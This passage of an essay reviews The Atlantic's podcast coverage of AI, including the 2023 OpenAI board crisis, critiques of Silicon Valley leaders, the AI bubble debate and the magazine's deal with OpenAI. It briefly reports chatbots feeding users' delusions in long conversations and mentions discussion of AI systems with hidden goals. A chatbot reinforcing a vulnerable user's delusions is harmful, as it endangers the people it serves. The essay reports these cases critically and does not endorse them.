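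The Atlantic covered the worst cases on Galaxy Brain, where Warzel interviewed the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill. She had spent a year documenting what people informally call "AI psychosis," in which long, intense conversations with a chatbot feed delusions or paranoia. One man came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. In another case, 16-year-old Adam Raine exchanged his last messages with ChatGPT before he died by suicide.

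Individual stories can't show how common this is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 560,000 people, though many of them might have become ill even if they had never talked to a chatbot.

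## How did the show treat OpenAI and the AI companies?

*Radio Atlantic* never devoted an episode solely to OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, although the release of ChatGPT had started the boom the show was responding to. When it discussed the AI companies, it focused mainly on the beliefs and characters of the people who run technology firms, and later on the money investors had put into AI.

### The OpenAI board crisis

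OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit because they thought AI was too powerful to develop for profit alone. The research soon needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 they added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization and could dismiss the chief executive. Its duty was to pursue the mission rather than serve the investors.

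On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. Microsoft, which had put more than $10 billion into OpenAI, offered jobs to both men and to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

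*Radio Atlantic* did not cover this. Its next episode, released on Thanksgiving, 23 November, offered advice on arguing well from the writer Amanda Ripley and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox. The five after that were about cockroaches, evangelical Christians, the military under Donald Trump, sweaters and how to waste time. The Atlantic's own list has one episode for every Thursday in those weeks, so no weekly episode is missing.

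The magazine's writers covered the story in an article and on another company's podcast. Karen Hao, a contributing writer who was working on a book about OpenAI, and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" on 19 November, after interviews with ten current and former employees. Two days later they discussed it on The Ringer's *Inside the OpenAI Meltdown* with Ross Andersen, who had written a long feature on Altman for The Atlantic. The host, Derek Thompson, was also an Atlantic staff writer at the time.

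### What Hao and Warzel thought had happened

Hao and Warzel traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. Hao explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *The Saga at OpenAI*. Some employees had joined OpenAI to build popular products, and others because they trusted the nonprofit to slow down if the technology became dangerous. ChatGPT convinced both groups that they had been right. The product builders took its 100 million users as a reason to release more, and quickly. Those who feared for humanity's survival noticed that some users were using the tool in unexpected or abusive ways.

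The same split ran through the leadership. Altman and Brockman came from the world of start-ups, where growth is the point. Sutskever expected AI to overtake human intelligence soon, and at a company holiday party he had led employees in a chant of "feel the AGI." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can.)

This explains why OpenAI was under strain, but not why the board acted that Friday. Hao told Hendrix that outsiders had "absolutely no idea" why Altman lost his job, that it was unclear who was behind the leaks to the press, and that Sutskever might have led the plan or just been its messenger.

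Later evidence suggests that the board removed Altman more because it distrusted him than because of safety concerns. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because its relationship with Altman had broken down, not because it was worried about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, which makes the findings hard to check. Helen Toner, a director who left, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

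Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than 100 people for The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, and obtained the memos that had helped persuade the board. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found many small incidents that added up, rather than a single smoking gun. In one of the trivial ones, Altman had apparently told colleagues that he was a champion ping-pong player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office; he says that was probably a joke. The serious ones included allegations that he had concealed financial interests and misled directors and executives about which safety tests a product required.

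Altman told the reporters that he had been too eager to please people and was changing. Farrow was inclined to accept much of that. He did not think Altman was especially Machiavellian, though some of the people he interviewed did.

The two explanations overlap. A board whose job is to stop dangerous work learns most of what it knows from the chief executive, so it can't do that job if it can't rely on what he says, even when no particular product alarms it. Hao and Warzel correctly identified the pressures within two days, and later reporting added the specific complaint.

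Their emphasis on Microsoft is more dated now. Hao called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the "hidden king," because OpenAI ran on Microsoft's data centers and much of Microsoft's investment came as computing power instead of cash. OpenAI has since found other suppliers of computing power. A restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the for-profit company and OpenAI's nonprofit with about 26 percent, although the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors.

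Hao concluded that, whoever was in control, a handful of people had nearly changed the direction of an important technology in private while almost everybody else could only watch. She thought governments were making this worse by relying on the companies, especially OpenAI, for advice on how to regulate them.

### LaFrance's case against Silicon Valley

*Radio Atlantic* came closest to the crisis on 8 February 2024, when Adrienne LaFrance discussed techno-authoritarianism. The episode's description quotes a phrase from her March-issue article, *The Despots of Silicon Valley* (LaFrance, 2024), in which she calls it "authoritarian technocracy" and treats Altman's return as evidence of it.

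She began by claiming that the leaders of large technology companies share an ideology. In her account, they believe that technological progress is always good, that they should build anything they can, that privacy is out of date, and above all that nobody should limit their power. She then argued that they impose these beliefs, through their products, on billions of people who never voted for them and rarely understand what they have agreed to. On this view, the leaders rule in an authoritarian way even though they hold no public office.

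Much of LaFrance's evidence concerns Facebook, not AI. As a student, Mark Zuckerberg mocked the people who had trusted him with their personal data. In 2012 the company secretly changed what some users saw to find out whether it could affect their moods. LaFrance also blamed it for helping to incite genocide in Myanmar and for giving the rioters of 6 January 2021 a place to plan. She expected the AI companies to repeat the pattern. She quoted Altman's remark that building AGI ought to be "a project of governments," though he was working on it himself.

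Her other main example was "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," which the investor Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen named the Italian futurist F. T. Marinetti as one of his movement's patron saints and adapted a passage from Marinetti's manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology." Marinetti celebrated speed and violence before the First World War and helped write a fascist manifesto after it. LaFrance argued that contempt for tradition, combined with a sense of grievance, can turn into politics. She didn't call Andreessen a fascist, and she said that futurism didn't have to lead to fascism.

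She had once shared much of Andreessen's dislike of regulation and still worried that governments would do it badly. She also conceded that Altman might be the right person to run OpenAI. Along with regulation, she wanted universities to lead in developing new technology again and ordinary people to agree on better norms for using it.

The word *authoritarian* in LaFrance's label normally describes a government, which can imprison its critics. Facebook can't do that, and its users can leave. LaFrance partly accepted this objection, writing that the main dangers were not yet political in the traditional sense, but she thought that whoever sets the rules of online life has comparable power. Her comparison is reasonable for someone whose employer or school requires a particular product, but weaker for someone who merely finds Instagram hard to stop using.

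The stronger objection is to the idea of a single, coherent ideology. Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the campaigns against technology that he despised. OpenAI's founders had created a nonprofit because they took that risk seriously, and Sutskever still did when he voted to remove Altman. People who disagree about whether their work could end civilization don't share an ideology in any useful sense. A shared incentive may still make them behave alike, since each expects a rival to build the technology first. The difference matters because the race would probably continue even under leaders with better ideas, so changing their ideology, which argument might do, wouldn't be enough to stop it.

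Her voting figures are also weak evidence. She noted that Trump's share of the vote in Silicon Valley rose from 20 percent in 2016 to 23 percent in 2020, but that is a small change, and most of the area's voters don't run companies.

Within about a year, events had moved in the direction LaFrance feared, giving her better evidence and making her caution about politics "in the traditional sense" out of date. Elon Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led an effort to dismantle federal agencies. In WNYC Studios' *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America*, Evan Osnos of The New Yorker observed that the effort was still disrupting the government after Musk had moved on. By then LaFrance's term had competitors, and KQED asked the historian Margaret O'Mara to compare it with techno-fascism, techno-feudalism, tech oligarchy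 and cyber-populism.

In a dispute in February 2026, by contrast, the government was coercing an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a national security risk, and Anthropic sued. According to Marantz, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position while privately negotiating for the same contract, which OpenAI then won. LaFrance's theory fits Altman's conduct better than Anthropic's.

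### Swisher's case against the founders

Three weeks after LaFrance's episode, Kara Swisher came on to discuss her memoir, *Burn Book*. She had covered the industry since the 1990s, when she rented a house in rural Virginia to be near AOL's offices, as she told Axios in *Kara Swisher takes on the "boy-kings" of big tech in "Burn Book"* (2024). Her complaint is more personal than LaFrance's. In Prairie Public's *'Burn Book' chronicles a journalist's career covering Silicon Valley titans* (2024), an NPR interview, Steve Inskeep summarized her view that the founders were mostly awkward white men who had warped society with addictive products and misinformation. She also calls Amazon's Jeff Bezos venal.

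Swisher is an unusually well-placed witness because she knew many of these people before they were powerful. She also profited from them, since the conferences where she interviewed technology billionaires were lucrative. Readers have some reason to wonder why her disillusionment took so long, though a writer who mainly wanted to protect her access would hardly have written this book.

Explaining an industry by its founders' personalities is weak because nobody has counted the founders who failed. Many of them were presumably just as awkward and overconfident, but they harmed no one because few people used their products. Network effects and advertising made certain founders' blind spots a problem for everyone.

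OpenAI is a useful test of both guests' arguments because its founders had tried to guard against bad motives by giving a board the power to overrule the chief executive. The board used that power in November 2023, but within a week it lost to an investor with a great deal at stake and to employees whose shares in an $80 billion company might otherwise have become worthless. Some of those employees surely acted out of loyalty, or because the board wouldn't explain itself, but money seems to have mattered at least as much as anyone's philosophy or temperament.

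### Following the money

The show turned to money on 13 November 2025 with "What If AI Is a Bubble?" In a bubble, people buy an asset for more than its earnings justify because they expect to sell it for even more. Warzel had just co-written the magazine article "Here's How the AI Crash Happens" and discussed it on KQED with Brian Merchant, who thought AI might be "the ultimate bubble."

They worried that a sudden stop in AI spending would also hurt people who owned no technology shares, because that spending accounted for about 1.1 percentage points of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, a large part of the total. Technology stocks had also soared since 2022, though the companies' share of the profits of America's largest firms had not changed much.

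Four months later, Derek Thompson, who had expected one of the biggest bubbles in the history of capitalism, was having second thoughts. OpenAI and Anthropic had added billions of dollars in revenue within weeks, and he believed this was largely because of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The description of The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026) mentions the same surge, but also falling share prices at the companies paying for the data centers. Both can happen at once because customers may want AI very much while investors still doubt that the revenue will cover the cost of the buildings and chips.

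### The Atlantic's own deal with OpenAI

By the time of the bubble episode, The Atlantic had a business agreement with OpenAI, the company at the center of the boom. The magazine announced the deal on 29 May 2024. OpenAI could use the magazine's articles in its products, including ChatGPT, with credit and links. In return, the magazine would help shape how those products present news, and its product staff would get privileged access to OpenAI's technology to experiment with. Neither side published the price.

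Some of the magazine's journalists objected at once. Damon Beres, a senior editor who worked on its technology coverage, published an essay in The Atlantic titled "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI." The staff union said its members were "deeply troubled" by the deal and by how little management had told them about it. They also objected that an AI company might use their work to build a product that replaces it.

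The magazine's articles about OpenAI now commonly include a sentence disclosing the partnership. Only two of the podcast's seven AI episodes came out after the partnership was announced: Hanna Rosin's conversation with her simulated older self and the bubble episode. It is unclear whether either included a disclosure. Disclosure mattered more in the bubble episode, since a crash could hurt a company that was paying the magazine.

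### The sponsored series

*The Most Interesting Thing in AI* is a different kind of tie. Its host, Nicholas Thompson, is The Atlantic's chief executive, who runs the business but not the journalism, which Jeffrey Goldberg edits. In Long Lead's *Running on AI*, an interview about the book he wrote as chief executive, Thompson called AI both "the best editorial tool we've ever had" and a force that could "completely obliterate us."

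Atlantic Re:think, The Atlantic's studio for sponsored work, made the series, which began in December 2024. PwC's name appears in the web address for the first season. PwC is a consulting firm that advises businesses on AI, and its staff were the guests in two of that season's six episodes, one on how companies can use AI to stay competitive and the other on using it to meet environmental goals. PwC also had an interest in OpenAI's success because it had agreed in May 2024 to resell the business version of ChatGPT.

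The series is nevertheless much more than advertising. Its first guest was Geoffrey Hinton, and later ones included Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, who talked for 50 minutes about AI systems with hidden goals and how to guard against them. *Radio Atlantic* had discussed warnings like theirs in 2023 without having either man on. Atlantic Re:think had released 48 episodes by November 2026, giving AI far more time than *Radio Atlantic* had.

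Under these arrangements, The Atlantic earns money from companies whose fortunes depend on AI, including one that its reporters cover. That is a conflict of interest that readers and listeners should know about, but it is not evidence that anyone changed an episode. Showing that would take an editor's testimony, an internal message or a clear softening of the coverage after May 2024, and two episodes are too few to reveal a trend. The magazine's coverage since then leans critical, including Warzel's warning of a crash and his *Galaxy Brain* interview with Kashmir Hill about chatbots and delusions. The podcast's most obvious omission, the OpenAI board crisis, is hard to blame on the agreement because the crisis happened six months before the agreement was announced.
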